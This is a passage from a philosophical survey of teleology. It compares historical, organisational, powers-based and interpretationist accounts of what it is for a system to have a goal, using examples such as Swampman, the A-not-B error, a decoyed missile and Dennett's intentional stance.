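Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, replies with Millikan's broad notion of a norm as any measure from which things can depart. An average is a norm in this sense, although nobody is obliged to be average. On this reply, saying that the trout made a mistake means only that it departed from the pattern that explains why it snaps at things. This makes the standard acceptable, but weaker than the one many people have in mind when they call something a mistake.

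### New goals and an accidental duplicate

Nobody's ancestors looked for coronium, so no mechanism was selected for finding it. Millikan answers that an old mechanism can produce new purposes, which Capraru explains using Millikan's example of a chameleon. The chameleon's colour-changing mechanism was selected because it hid earlier chameleons. When the animal sits on a shade of green that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism acquires the function of hiding it against that shade. The pigment pattern it produces then has the derived function of hiding the chameleon here and now. Similarly, a human capacity to form intentions could have been selected because it helped people get things done, and it could give a chemist an intention that nobody has had before.

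Capraru objects that derived functions don't follow from Millikan's account of selection, because we could say without contradiction that the mechanism has a function and performs it by producing matching patterns, but that today's pattern has no function. If so, Millikan needs a separate rule for new purposes. Capraru points out that we can't avoid this rule by assigning the function to the match between skin and background, a kind of match that has occurred before, because that approach won't work for a pen. The pen's makers don't know who will use it or where, so it doesn't match anything in particular when it is made.

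A system with no history is harder for historical accounts to accommodate. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that an accident in a swamp produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, now known as Swampman. Suppose that Swampman walks to a fridge, opens it, finds it empty and looks in the cupboard. He appears to be looking for food and to have failed to find it in the fridge. But on a strict historical account he has no goal and has failed at nothing, because no past success explains any of his organs or habits. On the same account, Davidson would have a goal and would have failed in the same way if he did exactly the same thing.

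Capraru accepts that Swampman's traits have no functions, and relies on Neander's argument that this is less odd than it sounds. If the accident had instead produced an unfamiliar animal with a limp flap on its back, we couldn't tell from the animal's present state whether the flap was a broken wing or a healthy rudder. Swampman's case may seem easier to judge only because he looks like a man, and we know what a man's organs are for. But the argument is more convincing for organs than for goals, because Swampman's move from the fridge to the cupboard is evidence of what he is after, whereas the flap does nothing that would indicate its function.

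An account based on history also has trouble explaining what an animal is doing now. *Teleological Functionalism* argues that knowing what served our ancestors isn't enough to know what we are doing, let alone what we should be doing. Swampman may acquire goals once he has learned from a few successes, but it would be strange if his first walk to the fridge had no goal and an identical walk a month later did.

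### Selection with a goal added

Capraru thinks the usual theories require either too much selection or too little. In an example from Philip Kitcher, a population of moths has a wing pattern that was once selected as camouflage. Moths with better patterns appeared recently, but insecticide happened to kill them. Selection is therefore no longer maintaining the old pattern, yet the pattern's function is still camouflage. But if we require only that a trait helped its bearers to reproduce, we count lucky accidents as functions. Capraru imagines a pig whose ears looked so eerie in the moonlight that they frightened off a wolf. The pig survived and had descendants, but frightening wolves is not the function of their ears.

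Capraru combines causal history with the cybernetic idea of a goal to exclude such accidents while keeping the moths. He calls the states that flexible, self-adjusting systems tend to reach "homestates", to avoid assuming that they are purposes. Being in its loft is a homestate for a homing pigeon, which reaches the loft from many places and adjusts to the wind. A thing's originators are the systems whose flexible activity produced it. An organism is usually the originator of its own organs, and an engineer is an originator of a bridge. On his analysis, a thing has the function of producing an effect if the causal explanation of its origin makes it normal for the thing to produce that effect and so contribute to its originators' homestates.

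The wing pattern still has its function because camouflage helped earlier moths to survive, which explains why present moths have the pattern. The pig's lucky escape was one of the causes of its descendants' ears, but it doesn't explain why pigs have ears. Capraru would determine what is normal for an organ by looking at the beneficial effects of its precursors, giving more weight to recent ones and keeping those that were frequent enough to matter. On this account, ostrich wings have lost the function of flight because the ancestors that flew are too remote.

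Capraru treats human intentions in the same way. Our ancestors generally survived by fulfilling their intentions, so it is normal for an intention to be fulfilled. On this account, a new invention can have a function even if it has never worked, and one thing can have different functions for different originators. A bridge's function may be to connect two regions for the authorities, to look beautiful for its architects and to win votes for a politician. The analysis fits the missile that chases chimneys well, because the missile's function is to hit aircraft, while its homestate is reaching chimneys.

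The analysis explains why an unfulfilled intention counts as a failure, but it takes the intention's content for granted. Homestates don't supply that content, because Capraru defines them by what a system tends to reach, and the dog in the cave tends to reach the door, not the outside. We can say that its pawing has the function of getting it out if similar behaviour freed its ancestors, but that function depends on the ancestors' history, and the pawing of a duplicate dog without that history would lack it.

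### What keeps a living thing going

Organisational accounts identify functions by what a living system needs now in order to continue existing. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich defended such an account in 2017, basing teleology on what Barandiaran and Rama call constraint closure. A constraint limits or channels a process, as a blood vessel channels blood. Constraints are closed when they depend on one another for their continued existence. The heart needs oxygen that the lungs take in, and the lungs need blood that the heart pumps. If the heart stops, it fails to do something that the whole body, including the heart itself, depends on.

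This standard for failure doesn't depend on the past. Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat, because his body needs it as much as Davidson's body needs his. The standard can also be precise. Barandiaran and Rama note that the body needs the heart to pump at a certain rate, and that the right rate of breathing depends on how much someone has breathed in the last few minutes. Tugby quotes a related account by Mossio and colleagues, in which the goals of an organisationally closed system are the stable states "through which the system can exist".

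But organisms do many things that don't help them maintain themselves. Capraru cites an objection by Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez about sperm and eggs, whose functions concern the next generation, not the survival of the animal that produces them. Capraru's own example is the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which makes infected rodents seek out cats. When a cat eats the rodent, the parasite reproduces. The behaviour has the function of spreading the parasite, but it destroys the rodent and the particular pairing of rodent and parasite. Nahas finds that the self-maintenance approach explains how organisms can have purposes of their own, but restricts what teleological explanations can include. He prefers to say that agents pursue a way of life, which unites many goal-directed activities.

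### Goals in a web of habits

Barandiaran and Rama extend self-maintenance from the body to behaviour. A habit tends to maintain itself because each repetition makes the next one easier. An animal has many habits that support or interfere with one another, and together they make up a behavioural identity that the animal maintains. A particular goal belongs to a network of means and ends within this identity. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass, looks in the fridge and the pantry, and then tries a shop and a café. Each search is a means to getting the drink, and the drink is a means to feeling at ease among friends.

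They reject the simpler idea that a goal is an attractor, meaning any state towards which a system develops over time. If that were right, no system could fail to reach its goal, because its goal would be wherever it ended up. The final goal of every living thing would also be to die. They instead compare goals to attractors in a landscape that the agent's own activity keeps reshaping. Such an attractor can guide behaviour even if the agent can never reach it, as when a musician trains to perform in a hall that has been demolished.

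Barandiaran and Rama hold that behaviour is teleological only if its goal shapes it from start to finish. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking there to find it, because that goal didn't shape the walk. During the behaviour, the agent must be ready to compensate for disturbances or try another method. Afterwards, success must lead on to something else, and failure must have suitable consequences. The agent may adjust the method, replace it, or give up and turn to another goal. Repetition can also be suitable, as when someone knocks on a door several times, but a broken washing machine that endlessly repeats the same programme isn't trying to do anything.

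This gives us more evidence about the dog in the cave. If the dog starts to dig when pawing fails, then lies down far from the door and whines, these reactions suggest that it wanted to get out and not just to scratch the wood. But a dog that dies at the first scratch has no time to react. Barandiaran and Rama would say that its later reactions were already implied as dispositions or possibilities, so they have to explain which dispositions matter. Their conditions also refer repeatedly to "the goal", which a reductive definition cannot do. They don't claim to offer a reductive definition, since they regard goals as real things and criticise the earlier cyberneticists for being too reductive.

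### Why infants search in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in infants. An experimenter shows an infant of 8 to 12 months a toy and hides it at place A, where the infant finds it. They repeat this at least three times. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A again. More trials at A make the error more likely, as does a longer delay, unless the delay is very long. The classic error disappears at around 12 months.

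Experiments suggest that habits of movement are an important part of the explanation for the infant's error, so the error doesn't necessarily mean that the infant has forgotten where the toy is or doesn't understand that hidden objects stay put. Infants don't make the error reliably when they only have to look, and they do much better if they stand up for the trials at B after sitting for those at A. In another experiment, infants who had been going left to reach A moved to the opposite side of the table, where B was on their left. They kept going left and found the toy.

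Barandiaran and Rama, following the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, describe a conflict between the infant's memory of earlier movements, which favours A, and its short-term memory of seeing the toy hidden, which favours B. The infant may look towards B while crawling or reaching towards A. Barandiaran and Rama locate the error in this lack of coordination between routines that normally work together to get the toy. The same routines produce the correct searches at A, so the mistake doesn't require a faulty mechanism.

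Several findings support the view that the infant is trying to get the toy. If someone moves the box at A while an infant is crawling to it, the infant changes direction. After searching in the wrong place, infants look at other people more, as though something unexpected has happened. But Barandiaran and Rama found little published research on what infants do immediately after the mistake, and rely on psychologists' personal reports that some go straight from A to B. Going straight to B would be particularly useful evidence, because an infant that wanted only to repeat the movement would have no reason to go there.

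We also can't tell from the conflict alone which routine is mistaken. If the infant looks at B and reaches for A, the mistake could be in the looking or the reaching. We count the reach as the mistake because we think the infant wants the toy, which is at B. Barandiaran and Rama can say that both routines serve the higher goal of getting the toy, but then the error depends on that goal and not just on the conflict. Getting the toy in turn has to matter to the infant's web of habits, yet reaching for A strengthens one of those habits and leaves the infant just as able to carry on as before.

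## Goal-directedness as a basic feature of the world

We call the infant's reach for box A a mistake because we think the infant wants the toy. Reductionists try to explain what having that goal consists in using facts about behaviour, mechanism or history, but they repeatedly find cases where those facts fit several goals. Non-reductionists conclude that some systems simply are directed at ends. They hold that this directedness helps explain what the systems do, and that we should stop trying to reduce it to something else.

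### Laws that mention an end

The philosopher Charles Taylor defended a version of this view in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). (He is not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper on cybernetics.) An ordinary causal law links a kind of condition to the kind of event it leads to. In a teleological law, as Taylor understood it, the event happens because reaching some end requires it. For example, a rat turns left when getting the food requires a left turn, and swims when getting the food requires swimming. This requirement is a fact about the rat's situation before it moves, so the law doesn't involve a future cause. We can also test the law by changing the requirement and seeing whether the rat's behaviour changes too.

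A law of this form need not be basic. A homing missile turns left when a hit requires a left turn, but we can derive this from ordinary laws about its sensor and fins. Taylor claimed that there may be no such derivation for animals and people, and that only research can tell us whether there is one. This makes his position unusually easy to challenge, since every success in explaining behaviour by nerve cells counts against it.

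Taylor's kind of law can easily account for some failures. Getting the food can require a left turn even if the experimenter removes the food a second later. A trout that snaps at an artificial fly is harder to explain, because getting food doesn't require snapping at something inedible. We could say that the trout does what seems to it to be required, but this attributes something like a belief to it. A non-reductionist can accept that for a trout, but it is less plausible for a missile that chases a flare.

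In 2006 the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan asked what teleological causation would be like if it existed. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, explains their model, which uses the old idea that a stone seeks the centre of the Earth. Under their law, the stone at any moment continues in the way that will, for some period, move it towards its goal faster than any other available path would. The law covers only the next stretch of the path because a stone that took the quickest path overall would steer round a bucket hung below it, and falling stones don't do that. Going round the bucket would mean moving sideways for a while, so under Hawthorne and Nolan's law the stone falls in.

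This law resembles the extremal principles of physics, but we can also derive a thrown ball's path from the forces acting on it. In Hawthorne and Nolan's imagined world, the end itself would be part of the basic law. Because the law is a model of what teleological causation *would* be, it is no objection that, as Kodaj points out, the law is false of real stones, such as one released aboard the International Space Station.

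His counterexample is an imaginary Moon Stone. Every five seconds it jumps 99.9% of the remaining distance to the Moon, or the whole distance once it is within a kilometre. Released on Earth, about 380,000 kilometres from the Moon, it would be about 380 kilometres away after one jump, less than a kilometre away after two, and on the Moon after three. Its goal seems to be the Moon, but between jumps it falls towards the centre of the Earth, obeying Hawthorne and Nolan's law for a stone whose goal is the centre of the Earth.

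It is hard to have firm intuitions about the goals of such a stone, but Kodaj has a better objection, which is that most goals are not places and the fastest way to approach a goal is often not the best. A king who wants to conquer a country may delay his campaign to win more decisively, and an embryo doesn't develop into a baby as fast as chemistry allows. Hawthorne and Nolan show that we can state a law that includes an end, but their law is not a general account of what it is to have a goal.

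### Irreducible plasticity and persistence

Kodaj's own definition uses the reductionists' two marks of goal-directed behaviour: a system has the goal of reaching an outcome if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it. This becomes what he calls "spooky" or robust teleology if the disposition also doesn't reduce to the properties of the system's parts or of anything outside the system. A rat that finds its way to food from anywhere in a maze has a goal, but the goal is robustly teleological only if the rat's disposition doesn't reduce to facts about its cells and surroundings.

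Kodaj wants a clear definition of robust teleology because people who say that modern science abolished it ought to know what it is. His definition lets both sides agree that the rat has a goal while disagreeing about whether its disposition is strongly emergent, meaning that it belongs to the whole animal and doesn't reduce to its parts. Kodaj thinks arguments for emergence in organisms, minds and societies are easy to find. These arguments are controversial, and a missile is a poor candidate for emergence because engineers designed its steering from parts they understood.

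Treating goal-directedness as irreducible doesn't determine which outcome is the goal. Kodaj considers a rat that always touches its food with its snout before eating and always defecates afterwards. He argues that touching the food is plausibly part of the goal, but defecating is not, because an experimenter could prevent it and find that the rat still eats. The food also exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the rat. No experimenter can prevent this, but we can ignore it as a background condition because it is present whatever the rat does.

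These are good replies about by-products, but Scheffler's cat raises a different problem. The cat at the mousehole has a plastic and persistent disposition to catch mice and another to get cream. Getting cream isn't a by-product of catching mice, and both dispositions could be irreducible.

### Realism about powers

Many recent non-reductionists base goals on powers, which they believe in for reasons unrelated to goals. The main opponents of powers are categoricalists, who think that a thing's properties determine what it is like but not what it can do. On this view, the laws of nature determine how things with those properties behave, and the laws could have been different. Realists about powers think that a thing can't have a property without its dispositions, so a body with a certain mass must resist acceleration and attract other bodies.

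Tugby gives two reasons for preferring powers. First, categoricalists need laws external to the things they govern, and it is hard to explain what such laws are. Second, we learn about properties through their effects, so it is unclear how we could know anything about a property that was wholly distinct from what it does. Neither argument is conclusive. But a philosopher who accepts one of them already believes in properties that are directed at outcomes, and can use them to explain goals with few further assumptions.

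A power is at least partly defined by the outcome it is a power *for*, which philosophers call its manifestation. Solubility is a power for dissolving, even in a grain of salt that never gets wet. On this view, the cat would chase a mouse because of a power it already has, rather than having the power because it would chase one. The directedness of a power therefore looks much like that of a goal that is never reached, and it needs its own explanation.

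### Thoughts, relations and types

In a 2003 book, George Molnar compared powers, such as the solubility of salt, to thoughts. Someone can think about unicorns even though there aren't any, and salt can be directed at dissolving even if it never dissolves. Molnar concluded that powers have a physical form of intentionality. If he was right, we could say that a thermostat's setting is directed at 20 degrees without saying that the thermostat has a mind. But electrons have powers too, so Molnar also had to attribute intentionality to them.

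Few powers theorists have followed him. Tugby, drawing on the philosopher Anna Marmodoro, objects that we can have a belief about something without trying to bring it about, whereas a power produces its manifestation if nothing prevents it. Molnar also argued that powers can be indeterminate, as thoughts can. We can think of a pint pot as being somewhere on the bar without thinking of it in any particular place. Likewise, when an electron passes through a pair of slits, nobody can predict exactly where it will land. Alexander Bird replied that this confuses leaving out a detail, as the thought about the pot does, with not settling an outcome in advance, as the electron's power does. The electron will still land in one definite place.

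Explaining powers by intentionality may also get things backwards. Koons (1998) hopes to use a respectable notion of teleology to solve long-standing problems about intentionality, which he couldn't do if teleology already depended on intentionality.

Bird's own account, as Tugby describes it, treats directedness as a relation between properties. Fragility, for instance, is related to being struck and to breaking. Bird draws these relations as a graph in which each property is a point connected to others. A property's connections help make it the property it is. A goal-directed power would be a point connected to its goal.

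D. M. Armstrong thought that such accounts had a problem with powers that are never manifested. If nothing ever dissolves, solubility seems to be related to something that doesn't exist. Tugby answers that solubility is directed at dissolving as a type of event, rather than at any particular dissolving, and that types exist even if they have no instances. This is a form of Platonism. Aristotelians also believe in types but think each must have at least one instance, so Tugby thinks they would have to deny that anything is soluble in a world where nothing ever dissolves.

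Tugby's Platonism fits the search for coronium, because the type *finding coronium* exists although nobody ever found any. But it requires a realm of abstract objects, and other powers theorists, such as David Oderberg, think an Aristotelian view is good enough. Even if we accept that realm, the types *catching a mouse* and *drinking cream* both exist, so we still need to know which one the waiting cat's behaviour is directed at.

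### Kroll's theory and a decoyed missile

Nick Kroll treats directedness as basic. In *Teleological Dispositions*, he proposes that to have a disposition is to be in a state directed at an end. A fragile vase, for example, is in a state directed at the end that it breaks when struck. Kroll leaves "directed at" undefined but describes how directedness relates to the activation and manifestation of dispositions. When something activates a disposition, either the manifestation happens at once or a process directed at the manifestation begins. If that process continued without interruption, the end would come about *because* the process is directed at it.

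Activating a disposition takes more than the right stimulus. If someone drops a vase wrapped in bubble wrap, the vase hits the floor but doesn't begin to crack, so the fall hasn't activated its disposition to break. A swallowed poison that damages the victim's organs until an antidote stops it has activated its disposition, because a process began and was then interrupted. Kroll uses this distinction to deal with the problems that finks and masks pose for counterfactual analyses.

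Suppose a heat-seeking missile is disposed to hit an enemy aircraft when someone launches it with one in range. Even in storage, it is in a state directed at that end. The launch activates the disposition, and since the missile needs time to reach the aircraft, its flight is a process directed at a hit. The aircraft drops a flare, and the missile follows the flare and explodes harmlessly. If nothing had interrupted the flight, the missile would have hit the aircraft. It therefore had the goal of hitting the aircraft and failed, and we can say so without mentioning its designers or any past hits.

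But we could also describe the missile as disposed to reach the hottest object it detects. Its flight is then a process directed at the hottest object, which is the flare once the aircraft has dropped it. The missile reaches the flare, so nothing has interrupted the process and the missile has succeeded. Kroll's principles hold under both descriptions. They describe how a state, a process and an outcome are related for a given end, but we have to know the end before we can say whether the flare was an interruption. Kroll wanted to explain dispositions and wasn't offering a test for goals, so anyone who uses his theory to explain goals has to add a way to determine what the end is.

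### Goals as powers of organised systems

Tugby adds the reductionists' notions of plasticity and persistence. On his view, all powers are directed at ends, but only some of these ends are goals. A goal-directed power is a plastic and persistent power of an organised system, and the system's goal is whatever its characteristic goal-directed powers are directed at. Plastic and persistent behaviour is evidence of such a power, but the goal doesn't consist in the behaviour.

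The distinction between ends and goals partly answers an objection from Kodaj, who thinks that powers in general are not teleological. An electron repels other electrons, but it doesn't strive to, and it can't do so better or worse. Tugby can agree that the electron has no goal. But if Kodaj is right that the electron's directedness isn't teleological at all, then Tugby's account of the cat relies mostly on plasticity and persistence, which Nagel's account already included.

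The account handles many kinds of failure easily. A thing can have a power without exercising it, and something can interrupt the power's exercise. Tugby says that Ehring's bird of prey, which usually only wounds its victims, can still have the power to kill them if it has the right anatomy and psychology. The account also allows for a high failure rate. Kroll gives the example of a computer processor that is disposed to overheat under heavy use but almost never does, because engineers fit fans to prevent it.

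Tugby can also say what goal a missile has before launch. A missile in its holding bay is directed at destroying a target, but only latently, because nothing has activated its power. After launch, its goal-directedness is active. A missile scrapped after twenty years in storage therefore had a goal throughout, even though it never pursued it. The same is true of a thermostat that nobody switches on.

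Other powers are more remote. A kind doctor has the knowledge and strength to murder her patients, but it would be odd to call murder one of her goals. Tugby calls her power to heal immediate and her power to murder iterated, because she has only the power to *acquire* an immediate power to murder, which would happen if her character changed radically.

A system that fails because of how it is built raises a harder problem. The torpedo whose corrections are too strong is one such system. Nothing outside it interferes, and if the process continues without interruption, its swings to either side of the ship just get wider. By Kroll's principle, the process is therefore not directed at the ship. Tugby allows internal features to interfere with a power, so he could say that the oversized corrections interfere with the torpedo's power to hit. But the torpedo steers by these corrections, and without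 any corrections there would be no pursuit to interfere with. We could say that it has a power to hit ships that its own steering always blocks, or that it only has a power to swing about in response to ships. The second description is less natural, but the theory of powers does not exclude it.

### Does "unless interrupted" assume the goal?

A counterfactual analysis of goals became circular when it excluded whatever would prevent the goal from being reached. Kroll's principle contains a similar clause, and he agrees that such clauses are usually a way to dodge the problem. He defends his clause by arguing, from Stephen Makin's work on Aristotle, that a process directed at an end has a privileged stage that it reaches if nothing hinders it. Talk of interruption is therefore legitimate if the process really is directed at something.

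The clause assumes the end, but this isn't a vicious circle, because Kroll isn't trying to define directedness in other terms. The clause isn't trivial either. A reductionist could claim that a cat on a piano would play a sonata if nothing prevented it, by counting the cat's lack of lessons as an obstacle. Kroll can answer that the cat has no disposition to play sonatas, so no process directed at a sonata has begun that could be interrupted.

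Treating directedness as primitive makes the theory somewhat less informative. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman complained that Kroll's primitive directedness is no easier to understand than the dispositions it is supposed to explain. McKitrick also criticised the theory in *Indirect Directness*, and Tugby takes her comments to suggest that Kroll may be committed to types without instances, much as Tugby himself is. A non-reductionist can fairly reply that every theory has to leave something undefined, but in the case of the missile and the flare, the undefined notion is the one we need help applying.

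### Which power is the goal?

A cat has the power to catch mice, to drink cream and to hide under a sofa, and all three powers are plastic and persistent. If having such a power were enough to have the corresponding goal, a cat waiting at a mousehole would have far too many goals. The distinction between latent and active powers seems to solve this problem. Only the cat's power to catch mice is active, so its present goal is a mouse.

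This works once the cat is chasing something, but less clearly while the cat waits, because Kroll holds that nothing can activate a disposition unless its stimulus is present. If the stimulus for catching mice is the appearance of a mouse, then the power is inactive until one appears, and the cat isn't yet pursuing anything. We can avoid this by choosing a power that would be active while the cat waits, such as a power to hunt mice when hungry and near the smell of one. But a power to stay near the smell of mice would also be active, and it would give the cat a different goal. We prefer the hunting power because we already think the cat is hunting.

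The example of the doctor has a similar weakness. Tugby counts the doctor's power to heal as the immediate one because the doctor is benevolent, and being benevolent is largely a matter of having certain goals. A non-reductive theory allows this, but it means that we are relying on the doctor's goals to sort her powers, which were supposed to help us identify those goals.

Tugby's appeal to a system's *characteristic* powers is more useful for simple artefacts. We class something as a thermostat by its power to regulate temperature, whatever is inside it. Cats and people don't have one characteristic power in this way. Tugby's view therefore explains how there can be a fact about the cat's goal even if its behaviour doesn't settle what that goal is, but it does little to help us discover that fact.

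### Powers above the level of physics

Some philosophers doubt that cats and thermostats have powers. On their view, only fundamental things such as particles have real properties, and talk of a missile's power to hit aircraft is just a convenient summary of what its particles do. Bird is a realist about powers, but he argued in 2016 that other philosophers had attributed them too freely to large objects.

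Tugby replies that we should accept higher-level properties when they explain what lower-level ones can't. Nobody would understand what the thymus does for the immune system from a list of the movements of its electrons and protons. He adds that Bird now accepts evolved higher-level powers, and that Barbara Vetter has argued that Bird's reasons apply equally to artefacts.

Tugby thinks a higher-level power can be grounded in the powers of a system's parts, which means that it exists in virtue of them, without being reducible to them. This makes his view easier to accept than Kodaj's robust teleology, but it faces a difficulty with the missile. Suppose the missile's power is grounded in the powers of its sensor, circuits and fins. Those parts respond to heat, and a complete description of them fits both "hit the aircraft" and "reach the hottest object". If the parts nevertheless determine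 which of these is the goal, we would like to know how, and a reductionist could probably use the same explanation. If they don't, the missile's directedness at aircraft is something additional to the powers of its parts, which is hard to believe of a device that a factory assembled from components.

Tugby could answer that facts about the parts may determine the goal even though we can't work out the goal from them. This is consistent, and we might expect it if grounding isn't reduction. But then two people who disagree about the missile's goal couldn't settle the matter by examining the missile.

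### What a power explains

Molière's joke about opium applies to goals if saying that a cat has the power to catch mice tells us only that it sometimes catches them. But we usually learn more than this when we're told that something has a power. If we learn that an unfamiliar box is a thermostat, we can predict that it will turn the heating on when somebody opens a window, without knowing whether it contains a metal strip or a microchip. We also learn that the steady temperature of the room isn't a coincidence.

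Kodaj suggests a deeper kind of explanation. A rat that is after food will run, swim, climb or turn back, depending on the obstacle. If the rat's disposition to reach the food doesn't reduce to anything else, the only thing uniting these responses is that they lead to the food. The goal then explains why the rat has this set of tendencies, much as Taylor's law covers all the rat's movements in terms of what getting the food requires.

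This is the best case for thinking that goals explain something. Yet Nagel could also point out that the rat's movements have a common outcome, and he would make the same predictions about the next maze. The two accounts differ in whether that outcome belongs to the basic description of the rat or follows from how its brain works. Brain research could reasonably lead us to favour one account. If it revealed a detailed mechanism that produced all these responses, we would have less reason to think that the disposition was irreducible.

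### Goals that nothing could achieve

Ehring described a man called Smith who has the goal of accelerating a spaceship beyond the speed of light. The laws of physics rule this out, so Smith seems to have a goal but no power to achieve it. Ehring used the case against Nagel, and Tugby recognises that it may be as serious a problem for his own theory.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are powers to do impossible things. Vetter denies that there are, because she connects powers closely with what is possible. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan defend a wide range of dispositions with impossible manifestations. For example, a car might have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface, although no surface is frictionless. Tugby thinks his Platonism helps here. Scientists reason successfully about frictionless surfaces, so he argues that the property of being frictionless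 exists even though the laws of nature prevent anything from having it. If so, the property of travelling faster than light may exist too, and Smith's behaviour could be directed at it.

This gives Smith something to aim at, but Kroll's principle still raises a problem. If Smith's engines ran forever without interruption, the ship would get closer and closer to the speed of light but never pass it. The process would therefore not be directed at exceeding that speed, unless we count the laws of nature as an interruption.

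Tugby doubts that there are properties that nothing could have even in principle, such as being a ruler-and-compass construction that squares the circle. He leaves open whether behaviour can be goal-directed towards impossible outcomes like this. If it can, he suggests, this may be a special form of goal-directedness that doesn't involve a corresponding power. The goal could instead come from an agent's intention, since people can intend impossible things. Tugby admits that goals would then not all be of one kind.

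The division would matter less if only people had impossible goals, but machines may have them too. In 1966 a computer search found four fifth powers of whole numbers that add up to another fifth power, which Leonhard Euler had thought impossible. Suppose someone had changed the program to look for *two* such fifth powers. Mathematicians had proved in the 1820s that there are none, so the new search would have been bound to fail. The two programs would have worked in almost exactly the same way, so if either had a goal of its own, it is natural to think that both did. But if there are no powers to do what is logically impossible, only the first program had a power that could be its goal. Tugby could say that the second program's goal comes from the programmer's intention, but then the goal would not be a power of the system itself.

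## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

A computer that searches for two fifth powers that add up to another fifth power will never find them, but anyone who knows what it is searching for can predict a lot about it. It will keep trying new pairs of numbers, and it would stop if it came to a pair that worked. Interpretationists think a system has a goal if treating it as pursuing that goal explains or predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. They don't think we also have to find the goal in the system's parts, its history or an irreducible power.

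### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view. He distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what makes sense given what it wants and believes. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his claim that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, because taking the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them. Dennett thought we could call computers intentional systems without first deciding whether they really have beliefs.

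Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two stances using three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The third example is a computer that plays a game. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, contains a neural network that plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

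We can't predict the network's exact move from those four words. Dennett (1991) remarks in *Real Patterns* that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about nine in ten legal moves. That is still very useful to an opponent who cannot calculate what the machine's circuits will do.

### Real patterns

A description can be useful without being true, so an interpretationist has to say whether goals are more than convenient fictions. Dennett defended what he called mild realism. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, abstract points that we can't find by cutting an object open but that help us describe real forces. He meant this to apply to other mental states too, and we can extend it to goals.

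Dennett explained the "real" part with a picture made of 900 dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones to form stripes. He then added random noise, which changed the colour of some dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there isn't much noise, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes fewer. With more noise, the list of exceptions gets longer, until describing the stripes saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

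Dennett then applied this test to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. We can predict the whole grid perfectly by applying this rule. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough pattern of cells could work as a general-purpose computer, and so could play chess. To predict its next move from the rule, we would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If we treat it as a player trying to achieve checkmate, we can often work out a likely move in our heads. We could be wrong, because the chess program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. But someone who knew only the rule would miss a real pattern in the machine's behaviour.

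The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were real only if we could also find the pattern among structures in the brain. Dennett disagreed, because selection and learning can make behaviour orderly without storing the rules it follows, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without the bird containing a statement of them. An interpretationist can therefore say that a thermostat has a goal without first finding a part that represents 20 degrees.

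### Okasha's three verdicts

Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology report facts, project human habits of thought onto nature, or are useful without being literally true. He gives a different answer for each of three ways biologists and philosophers talk about goals.

Mayr and Nagel called processes as different as a tadpole's development and a salmon's journey home "goal-directed". Okasha doubts that these processes belong to one natural kind, since we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream by understanding how a salamander regrows a leg. Psychologists have also found that people tend, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none. Okasha thinks the broad category is objective only if its members share some internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal. Their behaviour isn't enough, partly because a salmon can be heading for a stream that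 has dried up.

Researchers who study animal minds use the term more narrowly, for behaviour caused by something like beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks some animals probably behave this way, such as scrub jays, which put off hiding food while other birds are watching. But he also describes *Portia*, a hunting spider that makes long detours around obstacles and loses sight of its prey on the way. It seems to plan its route, but experiments show that it chooses each direction by a simple rule about the horizontal lines it can see. An interpretationist can accept this result. If someone rearranged the lines, the rule would predict the spider's behaviour better than the supposed plan would, but "it is trying to reach its prey" may still be a good summary of what it does in the wild.

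Evolutionary biologists often write as if an organism's goal were to leave descendants. They may say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha thinks the bee doesn't literally want this, but that the description is valuable because an organism's traits really do mostly serve one overall end. This kind of description misleads us when the traits conflict. A parasite called the liver fluke makes infected ants climb blades of grass every evening, where sheep are more likely to eat them. A biologist could not make sense of the climb by treating such an ant as a single agent with a single goal.

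Dennett would give less weight to the difference between the jay and the bee, because he denied that there is a sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right, and adds that if there is such a line, no experiment could find it, because systems on either side of it would behave in the same way.

### Explaining the attempt

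Interpretationism handles failure well because we use goals to explain attempts, which happen whether or not they succeed. Suppose a cat spends ten nights at a mousehole and catches nothing. It stays while the smell of mice is fresh, turns its ears towards scratching in the wall, and leaves when someone blocks the hole. We could have predicted all this by supposing that the cat was waiting for a mouse, but not by supposing that it was waiting for cream. None of these predictions requires a mouse to appear.

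The intentional stance also lets us attribute false beliefs. A trout snaps at an artificial fly because it wants food and takes the fly for an insect. The chemists who looked for coronium believed it existed, and Hobbes believed the circle could be squared. In each case we can explain the behaviour by a goal, even though the agent could not reach it in that way, or at all.

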